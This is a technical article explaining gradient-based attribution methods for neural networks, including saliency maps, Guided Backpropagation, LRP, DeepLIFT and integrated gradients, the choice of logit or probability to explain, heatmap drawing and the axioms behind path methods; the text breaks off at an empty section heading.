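# Gradient-based attribution for deep networks with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

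## What an attribution is and why a plain gradient falls short

An attribution method divides the credit for one prediction of a neural network among its inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence, or the letters of a DNA sequence. The result, called an attribution, is a list of numbers, one per input feature. Each number measures how much that feature contributed to one output of the network for this input, and is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Most people encounter attributions as heatmaps, which are coloured pictures laid over the input.

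The demand for such lists came from a worry that networks can give the right answer for bad reasons. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Work on the problem grew quickly between 2016 and 2021 under the name explainable AI. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme of that name in 2016 and funded it until 2021. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all date from the start of that period, and all of them build on or react against the older, simpler method of looking directly at the network's gradient.

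### Networks, gradients and baselines

For attribution, a trained classifier is a function that takes numbers x_1 to x_n (pixel values, say) and returns one number per class. It computes these through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0) for a sum z, so negative sums become 0 and positive sums stay unchanged. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

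The gradient of an output is the list of its slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass. It starts with the number 1 at the chosen output and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights and the slopes of the nonlinearities along each path and adding where paths meet. A ReLU has slope 1 for a positive input and slope 0 for a negative one, so it lets the gradient through only if the unit was active for this particular input, which causes much of the trouble with gradients.

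Assigning credit for a prediction requires a point of comparison, which computing a gradient does not. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a baseline, an input x' that represents the absence of signal. Given a network F and an input x, the attribution is a vector (a_1, …, a_n) in which a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction F(x). They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause are already comparing it with what would have happened without that cause, and that the baseline makes this comparison explicit. They use a black image as the baseline for photographs and all-zero word vectors for text. The DeepLIFT papers call the baseline the reference.

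Given a baseline, we can score each feature by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the output when the feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all the orders in which the features can switch one at a time. With n features there are n! orders, far too many to enumerate for a 100 by 100 pixel image, so in practice people approximate the Shapley value.

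### Pictures made from gradients

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single decision by the gradient of the predicted class probability at that input. The sign of each entry gives the direction in which a small increase in the feature would move the probability, and the size gives the strength of the effect. They tested this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using 142 features of the molecule. Across 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic had positive gradients. Epoxides, a reactive group of atoms, usually make a molecule mutagenic, and the gradient for this feature was positive in almost all the epoxide-containing compounds that were not steroids. In almost all the steroids it was just below zero, which matches the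 immunity of steroids to epoxides that pharmacologists had described in 1983. These results are good evidence that a gradient can carry information about an individual case.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought the idea to deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned from the linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. To make a saliency map, they computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels and took absolute values. For a colour image, they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

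To see whether bright pixels lay on the object, they used the maps to start a segmentation program and entered the boxes it drew in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The error was 46.4 per cent, which is respectable for a network trained only on class labels. The winner, which had trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9 per cent. But the contest tests whether the map finds the object, and a network may well base its score on something else in the picture. Taking the absolute value also erases the difference between evidence for the class and evidence against it, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

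Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had a different aim. They wanted to find out which pattern in an image excites a given feature map, the grid of activations that one channel of a convolutional layer produces. Their deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, runs the trained network in reverse. After an ordinary forward pass they set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and then repeat three steps down to the pixels:

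- Unpooling puts each value back at the position where the maximum was. (A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so they record these positions on the way up.)
- Rectification sets negative values to zero.
- Filtering applies the network's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues found that DeconvNet's unpooling and filtering steps are exactly what backpropagation does. The two procedures differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation lets a signal through if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, while DeconvNet lets it through if the signal itself is positive, regardless of that input. Zeiler and Fergus justified this by noting that feature maps are never negative, so reconstructions of them should not be either.

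*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two conditions in a method called Guided Backpropagation. A signal passes back through a unit only if both the signal and the unit's forward input are positive. Negative signals belong to units that lower the activation being studied, so dropping them leaves a cleaner picture of what raises it. The example below applies the rules to made-up numbers.

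| Input to the ReLU, forward pass | Signal arriving from above, backward pass | Gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided Backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The main text of Sundararajan and colleagues has DeconvNet passing signals only through active ReLUs. That is true of Guided Backpropagation and not of DeconvNet, and their appendix applies the right rule.)

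The second row of the table shows the drawback of the cleaner picture. An example from the same appendix uses the network ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2)). At x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1 the output is 1, and without x_2 it would be 2, so x_2 halves the output. The signal passed back to x_2's ReLU is −1. Both DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard it, so x_2 gets an attribution of zero. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither procedure computes a true gradient. They judged their pictures by eye, for sharpness. Later experiments gave reason to distrust that standard, because the Guided Backpropagation picture hardly changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights.

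### Multiplying by the input

A gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. It doesn't measure how much of the current output is due to that feature. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is the right guide for deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Each of these figures is the gradient for that feature multiplied by the feature's value.

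*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) used this product, gradient × input, for deep networks. It keeps the sign and estimates how much the output would fall if the feature went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. Its baseline is therefore zero, even if the user never chose one. The heatmaps also look sharper than saliency maps, but this is weak evidence that the attributions are better, since Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the original photograph.

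Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts from bookkeeping and has no gradients in it. The output score is the total "relevance". Each unit hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in, and the total must stay the same from layer to layer. If unit i has activation a_i and the connection from i to j has weight w_ij, the basic rule is

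R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj) R_j

where h runs over all the units that feed j. At a ReLU nothing special happens: relevance passes straight through an active unit, and an inactive one, whose activation is 0, put nothing in and so inherits nothing.

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in the same 2016 paper that, in a network of ReLUs, this rule is gradient × input by another route. Count the bias among the inputs to unit j. The sum in the denominator is then simply a_j, the activation of j. Now apply the rule twice, from an output k to a hidden unit j and from j to an input i:

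R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / a_j) × (a_j w_jk / a_k) × R_k

The a_j cancels, leaving a_i × (Σ_j w_ij w_jk) × (R_k / a_k), where the sum runs over the active hidden units and equals the gradient of the output with respect to i. If the relevance at the top equals the logit, the last factor is 1 and the two methods agree exactly. If the user starts from another number, such as a probability, every attribution is multiplied by the same factor R_k / a_k, which is why people say the methods are equal up to scaling.

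Ancona and colleagues showed that basic LRP is gradient × input with the slope of each nonlinearity f replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope, so in a ReLU network basic LRP equals gradient × input and shares its flaws. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio becomes very large near zero, and in their experiments the attributions were then concentrated on a few features. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by its conservation requirement, which allows other rules, and the equality does not extend to those.

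### Saturation and thresholds

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as their test case. At the baseline x = 0, the ReLU outputs 1, so f(0) = 0. As x increases, f rises with slope 1 until x = 1, where the ReLU reaches 0 and f reaches 1. Beyond that point f is constant, so at the input x = 2 the output is still 1 and the gradient is 0.

Only one feature can have raised the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient assigns it zero. This is the saturation problem, in which the gradient is zero for an input that matters because the input has already had its full effect. Gradient × input gives 2 × 0 = 0, and basic LRP also gives 0. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation return 0 for a different reason. The signal reaching the ReLU on the backward pass is −1, and both methods drop negative signals, so they would return 0 even at x = 0.5, where the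 true slope is 1.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a two-input version, which amounts to replacing x with i_1 + i_2. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero for each. Removing one input at a time and recording the drop in output also gives zero for each, because the remaining input is enough to saturate the output at 1. The Shapley value does better because it averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched on. In either order, the first input raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input gets one half.

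Baehrens and colleagues had already warned that the gradient gives no meaningful explanation where the predicted probability is flat. Deep networks have many flat regions, including those created by inactive ReLUs and by the sigmoid and tanh gates of recurrent networks, which level off at both ends. It is harder to establish how often this spoils a real attribution. In a 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that recognises DNA sequences containing both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the sequence they show, gradient × input misses GATA entirely, but one sequence is weak evidence, and they did not trace the miss to saturation.

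The opposite error occurs at a threshold. Consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that the output is max(x − 10, 0). At x = 9.99, the output, the slope and gradient × input are all 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the slope is 1 and gradient × input is 10.01, about a thousand times the output. Adding the bias of −10 recovers the output, but heatmaps do not show biases. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore get very different heatmaps from a network that responds to them in nearly the same way.

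Both errors occur because gradient × input extends the slope at the input in a straight line back to zero, even though the slope changes along the way. In the saturated network, the line is flat and misses the function's earlier rise. At the threshold, the line is steep although the function was flat for almost the entire distance. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both correct this by using an explicit baseline. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input, while DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value at the baseline.

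Fixing the plain gradient's shortcomings leaves the user with more choices, and their order matters. The user first chooses which score to explain, because a logit and a probability from the same network can give different attributions. Next come the method, chosen partly for what can be proved about it, and the baseline, since changing it changes the attribution values for the same prediction. If the heatmap is noisy, the user can average attributions over slightly perturbed copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. If regions matter more than pixels, the user can compute the attribution at a late convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does. The choice of software comes after these, though some of them may already be set by its defaults without the user noticing. Before drawing conclusions from the attribution, the user has to test whether it depends on the trained network at all and whether it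 stays stable when irrelevant things change.

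## Choosing the score to explain and how to draw the result

An attribution explains a single number, so the user must choose that number before running any method. For a classifier, the two obvious candidates are a class's logit and its softmax probability. Both rank the classes the same way for a given image, but they can produce quite different feature attributions.

### Logits and probabilities

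Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the difference in their 2017 paper on DeepLIFT with a single sigmoid output, which turns a logit y into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−y)). The logit is y = x_1 + x_2 and the baseline is 0 for both inputs, so the probability at the baseline is 0.5. It can rise by at most another 0.5, so if the attributions have to add up to the change in the output, they can total at most 0.5.

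| Input (x_1, x_2) | Logit | Probability | Contributions to the logit | Contributions to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 50 | almost 1 | 50 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| (100, 100) | 200 | almost 1 | 100 and 100 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

From the first row to the second, x_1's contribution to the logit doubles while its contribution to the probability halves. (The paper's text puts the second output "very close to 0", which must be a slip for 1.) The halved figure is correct for the probability, since either input alone would have brought it close to 1. But it misleads anyone who compares scores across examples to see where the evidence was stronger, so Shrikumar and colleagues explain the logit.

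A saliency map made from the plain gradient of a probability can be blank when the prediction is very confident. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is about 2 × 10^(−22) at a logit of y = 50. Single-precision arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 there, so the computed slope is 0.

### A shift that softmax cancels

Explaining a single logit can also mislead, because it leaves out a feature's effect on the other classes. For example, suppose a network has two classes, A and B, with logits z_A = 3x_1 + x_2 and z_B = x_1 + 2x_2. At the input (1, 1), the logits are 4 and 3, and the probability of A is 0.73. With a baseline of zero, the attribution for z_A is (3, 1), so x_2 appears to support A. But x_2 adds more to B's logit than to A's, so setting it to 0 would raise the probability of A to 0.88.

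Now add 10x_2 to both logits, which makes them 14 and 13. This multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same e^10, so the probability of A is still 0.73. The two networks give the same probabilities on every input. But the attribution for z_A is now (3, 11), so the share of x_2 has risen from a quarter to nearly four fifths.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function g(x) to the logit f_i(x) of every class i changes each logit's gradient from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g. The probabilities, the training loss and their gradients stay the same. Since g can be anything, the gradient of a single logit can show any pattern without a change in the classifier's behaviour. Using a baseline x' does not help, because attributions that add up to the change in the logit must also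 distribute g(x) − g(x') among the features. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a case from VGG19, a standard image network. They increased every logit by ten times the sum of the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The predictions stayed the same, but Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logit highlighted the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probability did not change.

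Lerma and Lucas added that shift deliberately. In ordinary networks the logit maps usually do show the object, which is odd if their pattern is arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so a logit's gradient points towards a more typical image of the class. To test this, they trained several versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, including one with a training penalty that improved this image model and one with a penalty that worsened it. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured the accuracy. Gradients from the improved version were better at finding pixels that mattered little to the network's accuracy, and those from the worsened version were the worst. The improved version's gradients also found such pixels for the ordinary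 network better than that network's own gradients did. However, a simple penalty on the size of the gradient also worked well, so smoothness may account for part of the effect. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a logit map may show what the network has learned about how dogs look without explaining why it classified the image as "dog" rather than "wolf".

### Comparing classes

Explaining the difference between the two class scores fixes this, because the shared part cancels. In the two-class example, z_A − z_B = 2x_1 − x_2, so the attribution is (2, −1) with or without the added 10x_2, and x_2 now has the right sign. Shrikumar and colleagues used such differences on handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, they ranked the pixels by their attribution for 8 minus their attribution for 3 and erased up to 157 of the highest-ranked, a fifth of the image.

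If there is no particular rival class, they suggest subtracting the mean contribution over all n classes:

C'_i = C_i − (1/n) Σ_j C_j

Here C_i is a feature's contribution to the logit of class i. In the example this gives (1, −0.5), again regardless of the shift. But with many classes, the subtraction may change the map very little. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) subtracted the mean of the other classes' maps in a network that distinguishes 200 bird species, and the results looked almost the same as the plain logit maps.

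This is unsurprising given how such networks learn. The slope of the usual loss with respect to the logit of class c is p_c − t_c, where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. These slopes add up to zero over the classes, so gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Eriksson and colleagues used, shrinks that sum, so the mean contribution is already small. The shift is therefore less of a concern, because this kind of training gives the last layer no large function common to all classes, though a few similar classes can still share features.

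Those features are the more common problem. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) show a photograph of a black-footed albatross for which a network gave probabilities of 0.73 for northern fulmar and 0.22 for albatross. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. When they blurred the pixels with negative values in the albatross map, which should have raised the albatross probability, it fell below 0.05. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a similar case for layer-wise relevance propagation, whose maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" in one picture each showed both animals.

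Wang and Wang subtract a weighted average of the other classes' attributions, in which likelier classes count for more. Blurring by the resulting map raised the albatross's probability to 0.84. For gradient methods, this map is the same as the one for the probability apart from its scale, as the slope of softmax shows:

∂p_t/∂x = p_t (1 − p_t) × [∂z_t/∂x − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∂z_s/∂x], with α_s = p_s/(1 − p_t)

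The bracket is the weighted contrast for the target class t, and the factor in front of it makes the gradient vanish when the network is confident. The bracket alone is the exact gradient of the log-odds, log(p_t/(1 − p_t)) = z_t − log Σ_{s≠t} e^(z_s). The log-odds avoids both problems, because a shift common to all logits cancels and the score keeps rising as p_t approaches 1. With two classes, it is z_A − z_B.

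Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the effect on images where the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. The runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability averaged 0.29. Blurring everything except the regions with positive values for the runner-up raised this average to 0.46 with plain Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the weighted version. The weighted map's better result was expected, because the map is made from the probability and the test measures the probability. A map made from the logit is a poor guide to what will change the decision.

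Papers disagree about which score suits which method. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, suggest logits for Grad-CAM, because its gradients can vanish, and probabilities for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the whole path from the baseline. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite, with methods like Grad-CAM doing better on probabilities and integration methods on logits. Choosing the score to fit the question being asked is safer. A difference of logits or the log-odds fits "why this class and not another", while a plain logit fits only a rough comparison of evidence for one class across images. Many users never choose a score, because PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits and, as Wang and Wang point out, tools such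 as Captum then explain those.

### Regression, captions and generated text

A regression model has no softmax, so the score to explain is the predicted number. If the model predicts house prices in dollars, the attributions are also in dollars.

A language model is a classifier that runs again for every token (a word or piece of a word), with the whole vocabulary as its classes. For one generated token, the score can be its logit, as in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), or its log-probability. For a longer text y_1 to y_T produced from an input x, the usual score is the sum

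S = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum for whole answers, and *ABLE* (2026) uses it for each option of a multiple-choice question. The sum also works for an image caption, with the image as x. Explaining a single word in the caption, such as "frisbee", requires only that word's term.

At any single input, the gradients of a token's probability p and of log p are proportional, so a saliency map ranks the input tokens the same way for both. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p, which changes along the path. Using log p therefore gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is still unlikely.

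The user also has to decide which tokens can receive attribution. When a model translates "The dog is black" into French, the words "Le chien est" are both its output and part of its input for predicting the next word, "noir". Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran integrated gradients on a language model's answers to 120 questions. Tokens that the model had generated itself received 29 per cent of the attribution, and the question received 25 per cent. This is a reasonable measure of what helped predict the next token. To find out which words of the prompt mattered, the user should hold the generated words fixed and assign them no attribution.

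The difference between two class scores can also be explained in language models, where the classes are tokens. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied language models' mistakes by explaining the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a correct alternative. They accepted an alternative only if swapping it in corrected the rest of the answer and the two logits differed by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. On four benchmarks, only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures yielded such a pair, and the attributions were informative for some of those. *GrAInS* (2025) applies the same idea to whole answers by explaining a score that compares the log-probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred answer.

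### Turning the numbers into a picture

A colour image has three attributions per pixel, but a heatmap shows only one. If a pixel's values are +0.5 for red, −0.3 for green and +0.1 for blue, their sum is 0.3, the largest absolute value is 0.5, and the sum of absolute values is 0.9. Of these, only the sum of the signed values preserves the total attribution. For text, Tan and colleagues likewise sum the values over all the dimensions of a token's vector.

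The next choice is whether to keep the sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer gradient pictures for ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the sign of a gradient in these photographs depends on the background, since brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers the score for "ball", while brightening a white ball on a dark background raises it. The sign was useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. If the attribution is relative to a baseline, the sign is worth keeping for photographs too.

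A few pixels often have far larger attribution values than the rest, and if they set the colour scale, the map can look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then share the strongest colour, even if some of them have ten times the attribution of others.

Some people also multiply the map by the image, a step that gradient × input already includes. Doing this to improve the picture is risky because some of the product's sharpness comes from the photograph, and the product can hide the object. If black is stored as 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background will always be 0 in the product.

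The last step is to lay the map over the photograph. Eriksson and colleagues stretched theirs to the size of the image and overlaid it at 50 per cent opacity, with a colour scale running from blue through white to red and white fixed at zero. Their measurements agreed with those of Wang and Wang, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. They put this down to different drawing methods, but couldn't check because the original paper didn't describe how its heatmaps were drawn. Fixing white at zero also matters. Every value in their maps from one method, FullGrad, was negative, yet after rescaling the pictures showed red and blue regions like the others.

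An invented example with four pixels shows how much these choices can change the picture. Suppose the pixels have the attributions below for the logit of "dog". One person draws the absolute values on a scale up to the largest, while another keeps the signs and caps the values at 4.

| Pixel | Attribution | Absolute values, no cap | Signed values, capped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | +4 | 20% brightness | full red |
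| Ear | +3 | 15% brightness | 75% red |
| Leash | −4 | 20% brightness | full blue |
| Grass | +20 | 100% brightness | full red |

In the first drawing, the network seems to have recognised the dog by the grass, with weak support from the leash. In the second, it seems to have relied mostly on the dog's face, with some help from the grass, while the leash counted against the decision. Neither picture shows that the attributions add up to 23 and that the grass contributed 20. Readers can work this out only if the total, the cap and the largest value before capping appear next to the picture.

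## The axioms and what can be proved from them

Several methods can divide the chosen score among the features, and they often give different answers for the same prediction. Experiments to choose between them can be hard to interpret. One common test alters the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the score falls. But as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017, the score may fall only because the altered picture looks unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that people drew around the object, but a network can also use the surroundings. In the 2017 paper's photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. The box test can't show whether the network relied on the leaf or the method assigned the credit wrongly.

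Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not think of a test that would show whether a bad result came from unnatural test data, a network that had learned something odd, or a faulty attribution method. In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", they therefore proposed axioms, which are properties that an attribution should have whatever the network has learned. A proof can show that a method satisfies an axiom, and one small counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

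### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient, gradient × input, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation all break this axiom on the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where they give the only feature zero attribution.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they are built. For example, x_1 + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) both compute the larger of two inputs, so their attributions must agree. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training from two starting points can produce different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for the attributions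 to depend on which weights training happens to produce.

Gradients satisfy this axiom because the slope of a function does not depend on how anyone computes it. Backpropagation does go through the hidden units, but if f depends on x through a hidden quantity h, the chain rule guarantees that

df/dx = df/dh × dh/dx

whatever h is. With several hidden units, the products for each of them add up to the same slope.

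DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid flat regions by replacing slopes with ratios of finite changes, which they combine layer by layer as if the chain rule held, though in general it does not hold for such ratios. The 2017 paper expresses this failure as an inequality between ratios with a single intermediate h, but in that case the change in h cancels and the two sides are equal. The failure can occur when a unit has several inputs. For example, let f = ReLU(h) with h = x_1 + x_2 − 1, and suppose both inputs change from 0 to 1. Then h goes from −1 to 1 and f from 0 to 1, so f rises by 1/2 per unit of h. Since h rises by 1 per unit of x_1, chaining the ratios gives 1/2 for x_1. But switching x_1 alone from 0 to 1 changes f by 0 if x_2 is 0 and by 1 if x_2 is 1, never by 1/2.

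The result therefore depends on the intermediate quantities at which the method takes its ratios, and these can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of equivalent networks for which DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each produce two different attributions. However, in a ReLU network, the basic relevance propagation rule with biases included is the same as gradient × input, so it satisfies implementation invariance but violates sensitivity.

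### Completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. If a model sets an applicant's insurance premium at 900 dollars and the baseline's at 600, the attributions of the applicant's features must total 300. Completeness matters most when people use the output as a quantity and not just to pick the top class.

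Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness implies sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline and the others get zero attribution, the whole change in the output must be attributed to that feature. Integrated gradients gives the others zero because it multiplies by each feature's distance from the baseline. But Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that completeness alone does not require those zeros. A method that always attributed the entire change to the first feature would satisfy completeness but violate sensitivity whenever a change in the second feature alone changed the output.

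The dummy axiom, called "sensitivity(b)" in the 2017 paper, requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. If the output is 3x_1, then x_2 must get 0. This is the only axiom described here that rules out splitting the change in the output equally among all the features.

Linearity applies to weighted sums of networks. If a model averages the outputs of two networks, and a feature has an attribution of 4 for one and 2 for the other, its attribution for the average must be 3.

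Symmetry preservation applies to features that can be swapped without changing the model's output, such as x_1 and x_2 in sigmoid(x_1 + x_2). If both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, they must get equal attributions.

### Path methods and their origin in economics

Integrated gradients belongs to a larger family called path methods. A path γ leads from the baseline x', where γ(0) = x', to the input x, where γ(1) = x. The attribution of feature i is

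a_i = ∫_0^1 ∂F/∂x_i(γ(α)) × γ_i'(α) dα

The input changes gradually from x' to x, and at each small step the method multiplies the slope for each feature by the distance that feature moves. It then adds up each feature's products over all the steps. Integrated gradients uses a straight line from x' to x, so at any point every feature has covered the same fraction of its total change.

Four of the axioms follow almost directly from the definition of integrated gradients. At each small step along the path, the products of slope and change in each feature add up to the change in F, so over the whole path they add up to F(x) − F(x'), which is completeness. A feature that F ignores has slope zero everywhere, so it gets zero attribution. The slopes of a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sums of their slopes, so the method is linear. Implementation invariance holds because slopes depend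 only on the function the network computes.

The attributions still depend heavily on the path. Suppose F = x_1·x_2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), so the attributions must sum to 1. If x_1 increases first, F stays at 0 until x_2 starts to increase, so x_2 gets the full attribution of 1. If x_2 increases first, x_1 gets it all. On the straight line, each gets 1/2. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows this by drawing the path in a square, with x_1 on the horizontal axis and x_2 on the vertical. The attribution of x_1 is the area under the path, and the attribution of x_2 is the area above it.

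This mathematics comes from economics, where F is the cost of a shared project, the features are the amounts that different parties demand, and the attributions are their bills. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is the Aumann–Shapley method, which goes back to a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. All demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels, and each party pays, for each unit it demands, the average cost of an extra unit along the way. Suppose the cost is (x_1 + x_2)² and the demands are 1 and 2. At a fraction t of the full demands, an extra unit costs 6t, which averages 3 as t goes from 0 to 1, so the parties pay 3 and 6 of the total of 9. Billera, Heath and Raanan turned the theory into a pricing rule, as *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts, and in 1978 they applied it to internal telephone bills.

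### Two claims of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They rely for this on Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), which represents additive cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods, rather than proving it themselves. They also claim that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry, and they give their own proof of this.

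The idea of that proof is to take any other path and build a function on which it fails. Let every feature be 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, and suppose no feature ever moves backwards. If the path is not straight, then at some moment one feature, x_j, is ahead of another, x_i. They start and finish level, so there must be a stretch, from a common value a to a common value b, on which x_j is ahead all the way. Now define g(z) as 0 up to a, as z − a between a and b, and as b − a beyond that, and let

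F(x) = g(x_i) × g(x_j)

Swapping the two features leaves F unchanged, so they should get equal attributions. F changes only on the chosen stretch, where it behaves like the product x_1·x_2. The attributions are therefore again the two areas into which the path divides a square, this time with sides of length b − a. Because the path stays on one side of the diagonal, the areas are unequal, and x_i, which lags behind, gets the larger one.

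(This function follows the corrected version by Lerma and Lucas. The one in the original proof has two conflicting values where one feature is below a and the other above b.)

The claim would be false without the word "single". Switching features one at a time from baseline to actual value also follows a path, along the edges of a box, and each order of switching gives its own path. A single path of this kind treats symmetric features unequally, as x_1·x_2 showed. Averaging over all n! orders restores the symmetry, because every order in which x_i comes before x_j has a matching order with the two exchanged. This average is the Shapley value, and it satisfies all six axioms. The Shapley value and integrated gradients are closely related. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), averages over suitable stepwise walks tend to the Aumann–Shapley method in the limit.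 Roughly, these walks cut each feature's change into ever smaller steps and shuffle the steps of all the features together.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue against Shapley values on practical grounds. A single ordering of the features requires as many calls to the network as there are features, or 10,000 for a 100 by 100 image, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 calls in total. Shapley values also require running the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data, though they only speculate that this distorts the attributions. The two methods disagree on the minimum of two inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

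### What failed and how it was repaired

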